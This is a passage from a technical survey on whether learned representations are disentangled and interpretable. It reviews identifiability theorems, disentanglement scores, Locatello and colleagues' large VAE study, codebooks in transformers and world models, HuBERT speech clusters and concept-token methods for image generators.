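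LeJEPA had the highest accuracy on eight of the nine properties. Its margin over the other methods may be partly due to the set-up, because the probes used all 64 of LeJEPA's output dimensions but only the top 64 principal components of the other methods' 768 dimensions. The absolute scores are modest, at 60.5% for pose and 59.4% for background. The probes show that some annotated properties are partly decodable, but not that LeJEPA recovered the factors behind photographs, which may not be Gaussian, independent or among the 17 annotated properties.

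### Decodable factors on mixed axes

In LeJEPA's optimal embedding, a factor can be perfectly decodable even when every axis is a mixture of factors. If *h* = *Qz*, the probe that recovers size uses the weights in the corresponding column of *Q*, and its *R*² is 1 for any rotation *Q*. An *R*² above 0.999 is therefore compatible with axes that have no interpretable meaning. The squared correlations between one latent dimension and the *N* factors add up to one, so with 2,048 factors and a random rotation, a typical correlation between a dimension and a given factor is about 0.02.

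This ambiguity affects any method that receives only pairs of observations, not just LeJEPA. In this Gaussian world, rotating both views leaves the joint distribution of the pairs unchanged, so no such method can recover the axes without an additional assumption. Klindt and colleagues point out that their result reverses the situation in linear ICA, where Gaussian sources cannot be separated. Both results involve the same symmetry. Gaussian factors make the slowest features linear, and when the factors have equal rates, they also make every rotation equally good.

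| Result | What it assumes | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|---|
| Locatello and colleagues | Independent factors, separate unlabelled observations | Non-linear mixing |
| iVAE | An observed variable that changes the factors' distributions in enough ways | Order and a separate transformation of each factor, or linear mixing under weaker conditions |
| Kivva and colleagues | Gaussian mixture prior, piecewise affine decoder | Affine mixing, or order, scale and shift under stronger conditions |
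| Sprekeler and colleagues | Independent factors that change at different rates over time | Order and stretching of each factor |
| Klindt and colleagues | Paired views, Gaussian factors that change at similar rates | Rotation and reflection |

Even when these theorems leave only the order and scale of the dimensions undetermined, a person still has to work out what each one represents and can mislabel it, as in the example of the chequered cloth.

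### Do real data and networks carry enough bias?

Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a well-chosen model can exploit. A defender of unsupervised disentanglement could go further and argue that the theorem relies on contrived alternatives that no ordinary network would learn from ordinary images. This is plausible for strongly curved mixtures, because a decoder would need a complicated function to undo them, and a network biased towards simpler functions might never find them.

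The argument is much weaker against a plain rotation. The decoder can undo a rotation by changing its first-layer weights, so the rotated solution is no more complicated than the aligned one, and a general preference for smooth or simple functions will not distinguish them. To favour the aligned solution, the model needs something that treats its latent axes differently from other directions, as a VAE's diagonal noise does.

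Such a bias also has to suit the data. For example, one machine that draws discs might have a dial for size and a dial for brightness, while another has one dial that makes discs larger and brighter and one that makes them larger and dimmer. If every dial takes an independent standard Gaussian value, and the second machine combines its dials as *u* and *v* do above, the drawings from the two machines are indistinguishable. In the earlier linear example, diagonal noise favours the axes of size and brightness, which match the first machine's dials but not the second's.

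A reader might prefer axes such as size and brightness because people have words for those properties. Whether networks tend to learn axes that match human vocabulary is an empirical question that identifiability theorems don't address. If standard networks and datasets reliably supplied the right bias, repeated training runs should produce similarly disentangled axes. In experiments by Locatello and colleagues, however, random seeds and training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did.

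A small number of labels may supply the missing information. Locatello (2021), in *Enforcing and Discovering Structure in Machine Learning*, reports that labels for roughly 0.01% to 0.5% of the examples were enough to train and identify disentangled representations on seven datasets, even when the labels were imprecise. Someone still has to choose which factors to label, and that choice determines which axes count as correct.

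## Tests on data whose factors are known

A program draws each synthetic image from a list of values, which records every factor that varied. No complete record exists of the factors behind a photograph of a lemon, so a label such as "zoom level" always rests partly on judgement.

The best-known collection is dSprites, which Higgins and colleagues built to test β-VAE. Each image shows a white square, ellipse or heart on a black background, in one of six sizes, 40 orientations, 32 horizontal positions and 32 vertical positions. Each of the 737,280 combinations appears once, so the factors are independent. Similar collections show cars, toys or coloured objects in a room, and one, MPI3D, consists of real photographs of a robotic arm.

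Researchers can also set the factors themselves. For example, they can take 64 images that show objects of the same size but differ in every other factor, and check which latent dimension stays constant. This is rarely possible with real photographs. The factors in real photographs are also rarely independent, so datasets with known factors are an easier test than most real data.

### Two ways to score a representation

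The mutual information gap (MIG), introduced by Chen and colleagues, measures how far one dimension stands out as the carrier of a factor. If a disc has one of four equally common sizes, its size has an entropy *H* of 2 bits, which is the uncertainty about it before anyone looks at the representation. The mutual information *I* between a latent dimension and the size is the number of bits by which knowing that dimension reduces the uncertainty. If *z*ₐ carries the most information about size and *z*ᵦ the next most, the gap for size is

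(*I*(*z*ₐ; size) − *I*(*z*ᵦ; size)) / *H*(size),

and MIG is the average gap over all factors.

If the best dimension carries 1.5 bits about size and the next carries 0.5, the gap is (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5. If two dimensions carry 1 bit each, the gap is 0. Size may still be perfectly decodable when the gap is 0, since one dimension could separate the two larger sizes from the two smaller ones while the other separates the sizes within each pair.

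The DCI scores measure disentanglement, completeness and informativeness, which correspond roughly to modularity, compactness and explicitness. To compute them, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* fits decision trees that predict each factor from all the latent dimensions, and records how much each dimension contributes to each prediction. A dimension's disentanglement is 1 minus the entropy of its contributions across factors, scaled so that an even spread has an entropy of 1. If the factors are size and brightness, a dimension scores 1 when it contributes to size alone, 0.53 when its contributions are split 90:10 between the two, and 0 when they are split evenly. The overall disentanglement score averages these scores, giving more weight to dimensions that contribute more. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's spread across dimensions,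 and informativeness is the prediction error.

The same encoder can get the best possible score, 1, on MIG and the worst, 0, on DCI disentanglement. Suppose that size and brightness each take four values, numbered 0 to 3, and that an encoder stores 4 × size + brightness in one dimension and noise in the other. MIG is 1 because the first dimension carries all the information about both factors. DCI disentanglement is 0 because that dimension is equally important for predicting each factor. A person who reads the value 9 has to work out that it means size 2 and brightness 1. DCI disentanglement is the more relevant score for someone who wants each number to represent one property.

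### The 2019 study

Locatello and colleagues used such scores in a large test of Gaussian regularisers, published in the same paper as their impossibility theorem. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven data sets, using six methods with six regularisation strengths each and 50 random seeds per setting. The methods were β-VAE, β-TCVAE, FactorVAE, AnnealedVAE and two versions of DIP-VAE. AnnealedVAE gradually relaxes the limit on information during training, and DIP-VAE directly penalises correlations between latent dimensions. All the models had the same network architecture and ten latent dimensions. *A Sober Look* later extended the study to eight data sets and more than 14,000 models.

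The total correlation of the sampled latent vectors generally fell as regularisation became stronger, which is what the losses reward. But the total correlation of the encoder's means, which people normally use instead of the noisy samples, generally rose. DIP-VAE-I was the exception because it penalises correlations between the means.

Noise can hide a strong correlation. Suppose the means of two dimensions each have a variance of 0.1 and their correlation is 0.8, and the encoder adds independent noise with a variance of 0.9 to each. The samples then have a variance of 1 and a correlation of only 0.08. Their total correlation is about 0.003 nats, compared with 0.51 for the means. A penalty on the samples would therefore barely reflect the correlation between the means, which are the values a person reads.

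The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, on average over data sets and scores. Method and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and Locatello and colleagues attribute the remaining 41% to the random seed. These shares depend on the range of strengths they tried. Running the same code with different seeds can produce representations of very different quality. On the Cars3D images, the seed often made enough difference for a run with a poor setting to beat a run with a good one.

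The scores were part of the problem. Most were strongly correlated on dSprites and two of its variants, but only mildly on other data sets. *A Sober Look* compares two models trained on Shapes3D, a collection of rendered objects, whose traversals look about equally well separated. One has a MIG of 0.66 and the other 0.33, which would make the first twice as good, but their DCI disentanglement scores of 0.77 and 0.94 reverse the order. Changing how a score measures the link between factors and dimensions can also alter the ranking of models, even when the rest of the score stays the same. *A Sober Look* recommends the DCI calculation, ideally with both tree-based contributions and mutual information.

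Someone with unlabelled data cannot compute any of these scores, so they have to choose a model in another way. Locatello and colleagues tried the reconstruction error, the divergence from the prior, the full training objective and the total correlation, and found no consistent relationship between these and disentanglement. They also tried reusing settings from one data set on another. When only the seed changed, settings chosen for their high score did at least as well as random ones in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% on a different data set, and to 54.9% when the score was also different. Even good settings can give a poor result with a bad seed, and Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise a bad seed without labels.

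Researchers had also expected disentangled representations to make later learning easier. To test this, the study trained classifiers to predict the factors from each representation, and divided their accuracy with 100 training examples by their accuracy with 10,000. A high ratio means that accuracy drops little when there are fewer examples. More disentangled models did not reliably have higher ratios, although there were signs of a benefit on Shapes3D. The ratio is an imperfect measure, because a model that does badly with both 100 and 10,000 examples can still get a high ratio. The result is also weak evidence about readability, since a classifier can combine dimensions that a person would struggle to combine.

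### What later work changed

Within a year there was better evidence that disentanglement can be useful. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) cites benefits for fairness in machine learning, for visual reasoning puzzles and on real robot data. *A Sober Look* explains that tasks that depend on how information is arranged can gain more from disentanglement than tasks that only need it to be present. Reading one factor from one number depends on how the information is arranged.

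The commentary also mentions a way to choose settings without labels, which addresses the instability directly by favouring settings whose repeated runs produce similar representations. But agreement between runs shows only that the network and data consistently produce similar axes, which may not match any recorded factor. The commentary still calls unsupervised model selection an open challenge.

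Another response was to replace the Gaussian prior. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023), Hsu and colleagues give each latent dimension its own short list of learned values and replace each number in the encoder's output with the nearest value on its list. The possible latent vectors therefore form a grid, unlike in VQ-VAE, where each code is learned as a whole vector.

Unlike an isotropic Gaussian, a grid treats its axes differently from other directions. Suppose size and brightness take five values each, and each of two latent dimensions also allows five values. The aligned encoder fits all 25 kinds of disc into the grid. The mixed encoder can't, because *s* − *b* and *s* + *b* each take nine different values. Randomly shuffled codes would also fit, but the decoder would then need a complicated rule to draw the discs. Hsu and colleagues discourage such rules with an unusually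 strong penalty on large network weights.

They report that the quantised autoencoder was more modular and explicit than earlier methods, including VAEs with Gaussian priors, on standard image collections. This is evidence that a suitable bias can separate the factors, which the regularisers in the 2019 study did not do reliably. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem, which allows for success when the bias suits the data. The benchmarks suit this bias particularly well, since most of their factors take a limited number of values and occur in every combination. Factors that vary smoothly or depend on each other would be a harder test.

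### What a few labels buy

Labels can settle the choice of axes more directly. In *Disentangling Factors of Variation Using Few Labels*, Locatello, Tschannen and colleagues (2019) trained over 52,000 models on four data sets to find out how many labels are needed. They assumed that a person had labelled either 100 or 1,000 images.

The labels can be used to choose among models trained without them. For each set of labels, 36 versions of each of four VAE methods were trained and then scored on the labelled images alone. With only 100 labels, MIG and DCI disentanglement gave rankings similar to those most of the scores gave on 10,000 test images. SAP was less reliable. It requires a separate classifier for each dimension and factor, and on Cars3D a classifier would have to learn 183 types of car from 100 examples.

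Sorting each factor's labels into at most five coarse values did little harm to the agreement, and replacing 10% of the labels with random ones also did little. Labelling only two of the factors reduced the agreement more, though it remained high. Locatello and colleagues therefore recommend labelling many factors roughly over labelling a few precisely. *A Sober Look* cautions that scores computed from 100 examples vary more between repeated measurements than scores computed from 10,000.

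The other use is to add the labels to the training loss. An extra term penalises a latent dimension for differing from its assigned label, while the unlabelled images continue to train the rest of the model. With as few as 100 labels, this gave better disentanglement and better downstream predictions than using the labels only to choose a model. It also solves part of the naming problem, because if training ties the first dimension to the label "size", nobody has to guess from a traversal what that dimension represents, at least for images like the labelled ones.

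### When labelled concepts leak

On other images, a labelled dimension can carry information that its name doesn't suggest. This matters for concept-based models, which make predictions from a weighted sum of a few named quantities computed from the input. Such a model can explain a prediction by listing the concepts and their weights, but the explanation is accurate only if the names are.

*GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) describes an experiment by other researchers in which a model learned two concepts, "4" and "5", from labelled handwritten digits and was then shown only other digits. A classifier given only the two concept values could tell odd digits from even ones significantly better than chance, although neither concept should carry information about a 3 or an 8. This is called concept leakage. A concept value trained to measure how much an image resembles a 4 also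 varies among images of other digits, and a classifier can use that variation.

More labels for 4s and 5s do not fix the leakage. Marconato and colleagues argue that they can make it worse, because a concept that follows its target more closely may also reveal more about properties statistically linked to that target. They attribute leakage to using a model on inputs unlike its training data.

Their own model, GlanceNet, is a VAE with a Gaussian mixture prior, like VaDE, but each component belongs to a labelled class, and training pulls the latent vectors of that class's images towards it. Some latent dimensions hold the concepts and are used for the prediction. Only the decoder uses the others, so the model can reconstruct details without storing them in a concept. A further loss term trains the concept dimensions to match human labels, as in the few-label experiments.

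Marconato and colleagues define interpretability as alignment with the factors people understand. Each concept must depend on a single factor and rise or fall steadily with it. They allow several concepts to follow the same factor, which MIG would penalise. They also point out that mixing factors does not always confuse people. For example, rotating a pair of position axes gives another pair that is just as intuitive, but a disentanglement score would treat the rotated pair as a failure.

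To limit leakage, the model rejects unfamiliar inputs in two ways. If training used only 4s and 5s, a 3 may land far from both centroids, so the model makes no prediction. An 8 may land close to a centroid, but the decoder reconstructs it badly, so the model rejects it. This reconstruction check could also help with the discs on the chequered cloth. If the encoder measures only distance, the decoder will draw a disc of the usual diameter, so a disc twice as wide will produce a large error.

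Marconato and colleagues report better alignment and similar accuracy compared with earlier concept-based models. The alignment result comes from models trained with concept labels, so it doesn't show that a Gaussian mixture alone would produce readable concepts. Rejecting an input also leaves its latent representation unchanged. The concept values of a rejected 8 still contain information about it, so the protection works only if people don't use the values of rejected inputs.

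*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (2023) identifies two further weaknesses. GlanceNets need a moderate but non-trivial number of labels, and interpretability requires alignment with the concepts a particular person uses, which may differ from the factors that generated the data. A synthetic benchmark cannot reveal this difference because it scores a representation against the factors its designers listed.

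### Scoring without known factors

Most real data have no such list. Lang, Rahman and Liu (2026), in *A Unified Latent Space Disentanglement VAE Framework with Robust Disentanglement Effectiveness Evaluation*, propose scores that do without one, together with a model called bfVAE. Its loss is

reconstruction error + β |KL − *C*| + γ × total correlation.

KL is the divergence from the Gaussian prior. The target *C* starts at zero and rises during training, so the latent vector can gradually carry more information. With *C* = 0 and γ = 0, the model is an ordinary β-VAE.

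Lang and colleagues examine what each latent dimension does in two ways. They run a latent traversal on each dimension and record how much every decoded feature varies. They also fit a sparse linear model that predicts each dimension from the features. Both methods produce a table with a row for each dimension and a column for each feature. The order of dimensions differs between training runs, so they match similar rows across runs before averaging the tables.

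The latent space separation index (LSSI) condenses such a table into a number between 0 and 1. Its main factor is the total difference between rows divided by their total size. Suppose two dimensions affect four features with strengths (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The difference and the total size are both 4, so the index is 1. For (1, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 1), the difference is 2 and the total size is 6, so the index is 0.33. Two correction factors, both equal to 1 in these examples, lower the index if the dimensions affect few of the features or if one dimension dominates.

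The index can detect a rotation when each factor affects its own set of features. In the first example, turning the axes by 45 degrees would make both dimensions affect all four features equally, and the index would drop to 0. But many factors affect the same features. In dSprites, averaged over many images, moving a shape sideways changes much the same pixels as moving it up or down. An encoder whose axes matched horizontal and vertical position perfectly would therefore get an index close to 0 for that pair. A low LSSI can mean that the dimensions mix the factors or that the factors affect the same features. Lang and colleagues give the second explanation for bfVAE's LSSI of only 0.081 on gene-expression data, since a single gene can take part in several biological processes.

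LSSI was compared with scores based on known factors on two simulated tables, one with 15 features and four factors and the other with 100 features and six factors. On the smaller table, bfVAE had the highest LSSI based on traversals, at 0.89, and perfect or nearly perfect scores on two older tests. FactorVAE came second at 0.81, but its reconstruction error was almost three times that of bfVAE. On the larger table, FactorVAE had the higher LSSI, at 0.94 compared with 0.91 for bfVAE.

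Lang and colleagues' results do not fully support their claim that a higher LSSI consistently went with higher scores on the older tests. On the smaller table, DIP-VAE-I ranked third of six models on LSSI but last on Higgins and colleagues' score. The index also depends heavily on which table it summarises. For the same β-VAE networks and data, it was 0.37 with traversals and 0.91 with the linear model.

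LSSI cannot show what a dimension means, and Lang and colleagues describe it as a non-causal proxy for disentanglement. They name dimensions by looking at the features in each row and drawing on knowledge of the subject. In a data set of white wines, one dimension is associated with fixed acidity, citric acid and pH, and the name "acidity" is easy to defend because all three measurements concern acid. In statistics from the 2018 football World Cup, another is associated with fouls, red cards, free kicks and possession, which they interpret as game control, but a dimension that followed rough play could have a similar row. They describe a single dimension in a model of celebrity photographs as encoding both skin tone and illumination, so even a dimension that responds clearly to traversal can combine properties people would want to separate.

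The football names are especially tentative because the model learned from only 102 records, covering 51 matches. Lang and colleagues held back another 13 matches to check how well the model fits new data, but they did not test whether someone who knows only the name "game control" could predict which of those matches would score high on that dimension.

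## Tests of whether codes and clusters match concepts

A code's name is easier to check than a dimension's name, such as "game control", because a code is either active on an input or not. For a code named "month", an investigator can compute precision (the share of the code's activations that fall on a month) and recall (the share of all months on which the code is active). They can also switch the code on and see whether the network's output changes as expected from the name.

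### Codes inside a language model

In *Codebook Features*, Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023) ran both kinds of test on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier in the text, and a feedforward block, which processes each position separately. They added a codebook to trained transformers after every head, every block or both. The network compares its activation vector *a* with each code *c* by cosine similarity, *a*·*c*/(|*a*||*c*|), and replaces *a* with the sum of the *k* most similar codes. With *k* = 1 and 10,000 codes, a codebook passes on at most 14 bits per position, while an ordinary vector of 1,024 sixteen-bit numbers can hold 16,384 bits.

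Training then continues on the original task, predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). A second loss term pulls the chosen codes towards the activations they replace. The codes only need to contain what helps the network predict, whereas codes in a VQ-VAE must contain enough to reconstruct the input.

The first test used sequences with a known structure. A program moved at random among 100 numbered states, each with ten permitted successors, and the network received the state numbers one digit at a time. Some codes were active on the second digit of one particular state, such as the 0 in 40. Others responded to a state together with the digit after it. There are 686 such combinations, and a feedforward block in this network has only 128 neurons, too few to have one for each combination. The codes for single states had an average precision of 97.1%, compared with 70.5% for the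 best neuron at the same recall.

Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the active codes in the feedforward blocks with those for a different state. Over 500 random transitions, the network's predictions shifted most of the way to those for the new state. When they used the codes for a state plus a digit, the new predictions were almost identical to the target. Swapping codes in only one block had a much smaller effect, so no single code holds all of the network's information about the current state.

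These are good results, but the codes come from a network that did the task badly. It produced permitted transitions 63.7% of the time, compared with 96.8% for the same network without codebooks. Increasing *k* from 1 to 128 and using a larger codebook raised this to 95.8%, but left 128 active codes to interpret at each position instead of one. The precision figure also covers only codes already identified as state codes. Several states often shared a code, usually states with similar successors, and some codes followed no discernible pattern.

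The second test used ordinary text. In a model with 410 million parameters trained on Wikipedia articles, Tamkin and colleagues found codes for months, for names starting with B and for years in the 2000s. They chose a set of such codes, wrote a search pattern for each, and compared each code with the best neuron, again at equal recall. The codes' average precision was more than 30% higher. They acknowledge that the comparison may favour codes slightly, because they wrote the patterns for codes that already looked meaningful.

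A code can also be active on a word next to the one that explains it. In a smaller model trained on children's stories, a code for fighting could be active on "the" but not on the neighbouring word "quarrel", so someone who looked only at the words where the code was active might miss the pattern.

To find codes for whole topics, Tamkin and colleagues selected codes that were active on more than half the tokens in some passage, then kept those whose other examples fitted the same topic. They switched these codes on while the Wikipedia model generated text. Each attention head normally uses eight codes. In one version, the topic codes replaced only those that matched the activation least well, and in the other, a topic code replaced all eight.

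| Topic | Topic codes found | Texts on topic, normally | With some codes replaced | With all codes replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video games | 18 | 2.5% | 55.0% | 75.0% |
| Football | 18 | 7.5% | 47.5% | 95.0% |
| Films | 12 | 27.5% | 42.5% | 90.0% |
| Songs | 17 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 85.0% |

The effect is large, and the codes clearly influence what the model writes. But the counting method is crude, because any text containing "game" counted as being about video games, even if it was a report of a football game. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 texts per condition. The test also switched on a dozen or more codes for each topic, so it doesn't show that any one of them means "football". A code that makes the model write about football when switched on may also be active on other subjects during normal use, and only a precision test can rule that out.

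The readable codes belong to a retrained network rather than the original one. The Wikipedia model predicted 50.5% of tokens correctly without codebooks and 46.7% with eight codes per head. The lower figure is about the accuracy of a model with 160 million parameters.

### A world model with 512 codes

Eaton, Balloch and colleagues (2024), in *The Interpretability of Codebooks in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning is Limited*, tested codes without first selecting the promising ones. They studied IRIS, an agent that trains a network, called a world model, to predict how the agent's surroundings will change. An encoder turns each frame of a game into codes from a codebook of 512, a transformer predicts the next codes, and a decoder turns codes back into images. The agent played Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft, where it collects resources among grass, water and stone. If codes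 stood for things in the game, one code might mean "water" wherever water appeared.

After training the agent, Eaton and colleagues recorded 127,434 steps from 714 episodes. They used Grad-CAM, which combines a network's activations and gradients to estimate which parts of an image matter for a chosen quantity. They masked out all codes but one to get a separate heatmap for each code in each frame. They then cut out the regions with high values and compared cut-outs for the same code.

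About 90% of the heatmaps contained nothing but zeros. Eaton and colleagues dropped these, which left 205,231 heatmaps covering 477 of the 512 codes.

ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, turned every crop into a vector. A code's consistency score was the average cosine similarity between the vectors of its crops and their mean. Most codes scored about the same as a baseline of randomly chosen crops, and only a handful stood out. Inspecting the crops gave the same impression. One code consistently picked out the numbers in the agent's inventory, and a few others mostly picked out stone, grass or water. The crops for most codes had no common content.

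Pairs of codes did not help much, though two codes might together identify something that neither identifies alone. The crops for the two most frequent pairs were very consistent, but each pair appeared in only about 0.1% of frames. One pair appeared only in a single episode, in which neighbouring frames look alike anyway.

Eaton and colleagues suggest a plausible reason. The model is trained to reconstruct the whole frame from all its codes together, and the encoder is deep enough for every code to depend on the entire image. The loss does not favour a single code for water over several codes that each carry part of the information about water, grass and position.

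The experiment has serious limits as a test of codebooks in general. It covers only one agent in one game. Grad-CAM keeps only positive contributions, so a code with an empty heatmap may still have had an effect. The surviving 10% may also be unrepresentative of how the codes work. Each code's heatmaps tended to highlight the same part of the screen, especially if the code was common. A code that recorded something about the lower left corner would therefore yield crops with mixed contents even if its role was consistent.

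The scores also depend on ResNet50, which was trained on photographs, whereas Crafter's frames are simple computer graphics. If ResNet50 gives all Crafter crops similar vectors, random crops will score highly, and a code that reliably marks stone may score barely higher. However, ResNet50 did distinguish the few codes that also looked consistent to the eye, so the difference between photographs and game frames probably does not explain the whole result. Swapping codes and looking at the decoded frames would have tested the codes' roles more directly.

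Eaton and colleagues write that they disprove the intuition that quantisation alone is sufficient for interpretability. One clear failure is enough to disprove it, but doesn't show that codes are usually uninterpretable. Tamkin and colleagues searched large codebooks for codes that looked meaningful and found many, while Eaton and colleagues sampled codes by how often they occurred and found that most had no clear meaning. Both results could hold for the same network. The networks also had different tasks, and predicting text may favour codes for separate topics or states more than reconstructing a picture does.

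### Clusters of speech sounds

Speech allows a more systematic test because software can align a recording with its transcript and label each short frame with a phone, an individual speech sound. Researchers can then compare every cluster with linguists' existing list of phones.

Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021), in *HuBERT*, scored the clusters that serve as targets for their network. Their main measure, phone-normalised mutual information (PNMI), is the share of the uncertainty about the phone that knowing the cluster removes:

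PNMI = 1 − *H*(phone | cluster)/*H*(phone).

*H* is entropy, as in the mutual information gap. If each cluster narrows four equally common phones down to two equally likely ones, PNMI is 0.5.

With 500 clusters, k-means on standard measurements of the sound spectrum reached a PNMI of 0.28. Clustering the features of a HuBERT network after its second round of training raised this to 0.70. A supervised reference reached 0.81, but it used 8,976 units, and PNMI tends to rise with the number of units. The scores hardly depended on the starting point of k-means, with a standard deviation of at most 0.012 over ten runs with the same settings. Training on cluster targets, without any phone labels, therefore produced features whose clusters match phones much better than the original targets did.

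PNMI can be high even when each phone is split among several clusters. English has about 40 phones, so 500 clusters must divide most of them into several parts. *Analysing Discrete Self Supervised Speech Representation for Spoken Language Modeling* (2023) reports that the same phoneme gets different units in different contexts, and that units correspond more closely to phonemes than to a speaker's identity or gender. *An Empirical Analysis of Discrete Unit Representations in Speech Language Modeling Pre-training* (2025) likewise finds that many of 250 clusters of features from WavLM, a network similar to HuBERT, specialise in particular phonemes. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Self-supervised Discrete Representations of Speech* (2023) describes the units as events smaller than a phoneme and finds that vowels spread over more of them than consonants do. A cluster may therefore be better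 described as "part of an *a* after a *b*" than as "*a*".

The match is weaker in languages absent from the network's initial training. In *DiscoPhon*, Poli, Khentout and colleagues (2026) trained HuBERT networks on many languages and tested them on twelve others, including Basque, Thai and Wolof. With 256 clusters, average PNMI was between 0.47 and 0.58, depending on the training data, the group of test languages and whether the network had ten hours of further training on the new language. These figures are not directly comparable with those for English, because the training data, number of clusters and languages all differ.

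Poli and colleagues also tested whether the clusters could produce a usable transcript. They labelled each cluster with its most common phoneme, merged consecutive repeats, and counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the result. HuBERT's error rate, which is this count divided by the number of phonemes, was between 96% and 127%. The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript can contain far too many sounds. For example, if an *a* lasts five frames and the clusters label them *a*, *a*, *e*, *a*, *a*, four of the five frames are right, but the transcript is *a*, *e*, *a*, which has two extra sounds. Clusters can therefore carry much of the information about phonemes and still give a poor transcript.

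SpidR, a newer type of network, did better, with error rates between 62% and 85%. In the version with the lowest error rates, extra sounds still made up 69% of the errors after further training. That version's error rate ranged from 41% for Basque to 96% for Mandarin, so a result for one language is a poor guide to another.

The strictest test allowed only as many clusters as the language has phonemes, plus one for silence, and required each phoneme to have its own cluster. HuBERT's error rate then rose to between 174% and 272%. Common sounds occupy several clusters, which leaves too few for the rare ones, so some clusters received the name of a phoneme they represented badly. Such clusters help identify which phoneme a frame probably contains, but they do not provide a list of the language's phonemes. The names also came from labelled recordings rather than from the clustering.

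### Changing the targets to test for a cause

In *Cluster Assignments in Soft Targets Shape Speech Representations*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what the cluster targets contribute to the network, which agreement between clusters and phones does not show. They changed the targets in the first phase of S-JEPA's training, when the network learns to predict soft assignments to 100 fixed clusters.

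Suppose a frame belongs to cluster 12 with probability 0.7, cluster 30 with probability 0.2 and cluster 31 with probability 0.1. The altered target keeps 0.7 on cluster 12 but might put 0.2 on cluster 85 and 0.1 on cluster 4. Each frame has its own random reassignment, which is fixed throughout training. The most likely cluster and the probability values are unchanged, so the target is as uncertain as before, but it no longer contains correct information about which other clusters the frame resembles.

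He and colleagues trained networks on both versions with three random seeds. For each seed, the two networks had the same starting parameters, data order and hidden stretches of speech. They then froze the encoders and fitted linear probes. Phone accuracy was higher with the original targets in all three pairs, by 1.55, 0.12 and 1.07 percentage points.

A second probe predicted how the sound spectrum curved over time. He and colleagues first removed whatever a linear model could predict from the current spectrum, the phone, the most likely cluster and a few other properties. When encoders were trained on the original targets, the share of the remaining variance that the probe explained was higher by 0.026, 0.025 and 0.017. The original smaller probabilities were also easier to recover from these encoders, which is less surprising because the other encoders had learned from different probabilities.

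Versions in which a quarter, half or three quarters of the frames kept their original targets followed the same overall trend. For one seed, He and colleagues continued training both networks with S-JEPA's normal second phase, in which each network generates its own targets. After 100,000 updates, the gap in phone accuracy was 1.77 points, while the gap in the spectral test had shrunk from 0.026 to 0.005.

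The paired networks differed only in their targets, so the experiment is good evidence that the smaller probabilities affect what the encoder learns. It is stronger evidence than the entropies reported for S-JEPA itself, which had no matched comparison. However, the effect on phones is small, and close to zero for one seed. If the reassignment had no effect, all three differences would still favour the original targets one time in eight. The networks were also trained on only 20 hours of speech.

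The design also leaves open whether the original smaller probabilities teach the network which sounds are alike or the random ones add noise that makes learning harder. Training a third group of networks on targets that spread the remaining probability evenly could help distinguish these explanations.

The 1.55-point gain in probe accuracy measures an improvement in decodability. None of these results show whether any cluster stands for a phone, or whether someone could label a cluster correctly after listening to its members.

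### Combinations of codes in images

Image generators can also help show how large a readable unit has to be. *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents CORTEX, a method that starts from a concept and looks for the set of codes that represents it. The paper tests CORTEX mainly on VQGAN, which generates an image from a 16 × 16 grid of codes chosen from a codebook of 16,384.

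Yang and colleagues generated a million images covering the 1,000 ImageNet categories and trained a classifier to predict each image's category from its codes. The best version was right 53% of the time. For each image, they used the classifier's gradients to find the 20 codes that mattered most for the category. They then collected the 100 codes that appeared most often in these lists for a category such as goldfinches. They used the classifier to filter out background, because a simple count of common codes would include those for branches and sky.

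To check the sets, they covered the corresponding patches in new images, about 42 of 256 on average, and ran four ordinary image classifiers on the results. ResNet50's accuracy fell by 46.6 percentage points, from 56.1%. Without the filter, covering the patches of the 100 most common codes hid 64 patches and lowered accuracy by 41.9 points. The filter therefore found patches that mattered more for recognition, but its advantage was modest. The advantage also depended on the classifier, since one vision transformer's accuracy fell by only 9.5 points with the filter and 7.3 without it. The test shows that the codes cover parts of the image that matter for recognition. It is weaker evidence of what the codes mean, because hiding a goldfinch's head would make the bird harder to recognise whatever the codes under it represented.

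Another experiment changed the codes instead of hiding them. The program searched the codebook for 16 codes that would make part of a bird image look like a different species. One classifier's probability for the target species rose from 0.016 to 0.178, while its probability for the original species fell from 0.795 to 0.505. An indirect search, which optimised continuous vectors and then rounded them to the nearest codes, raised the target species' probability by less. Some combinations of codes can therefore make an image more closely resemble a concept, although in this example the original species remained far more likely.

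A set of codes can be useful even if nobody can say what each code represents. Yang and colleagues used DALL-E mini, a model that draws images from text, to make pictures of white doctors and of black doctors, and found ten codes characteristic of each. In 2,000 pictures from the neutral prompt "A doctor in the hospital", codes from the white-doctor set appeared 8.55 times per image and codes from the black-doctor set 2.32 times. This suggests that the model is biased toward drawing white doctors by default. But the codes could reflect anything that differed between the two groups of pictures, including lighting or background, so a person would still have to look at the images to check.

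The size of the sets suggests that single codes may be hard to interpret. With 1,000 concepts, 100 codes per concept and a codebook of 16,384, each code belongs to about six sets on average, or more if some codes are never used. Some overlap is expected because many birds have similar feathers and eyes, so a code might be accurately named "eye" without being specific to one species. Yang and colleagues show single codes that seem to have such names, including one that repeatedly falls on the flame in pictures of candles and another that falls on the red crown of the black grouse. However, each example comes from a single category, and a code that marks flames in pictures of candles could mark yellow petals in pictures of flowers.

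## Studies with human readers

Some researchers directly test whether people can use a representation by giving them tasks that should be easier for someone who understands its latent dimensions or clusters. Agreement with phone labels or known factors doesn't show that people can use the representation.

### Finding the word that doesn't belong

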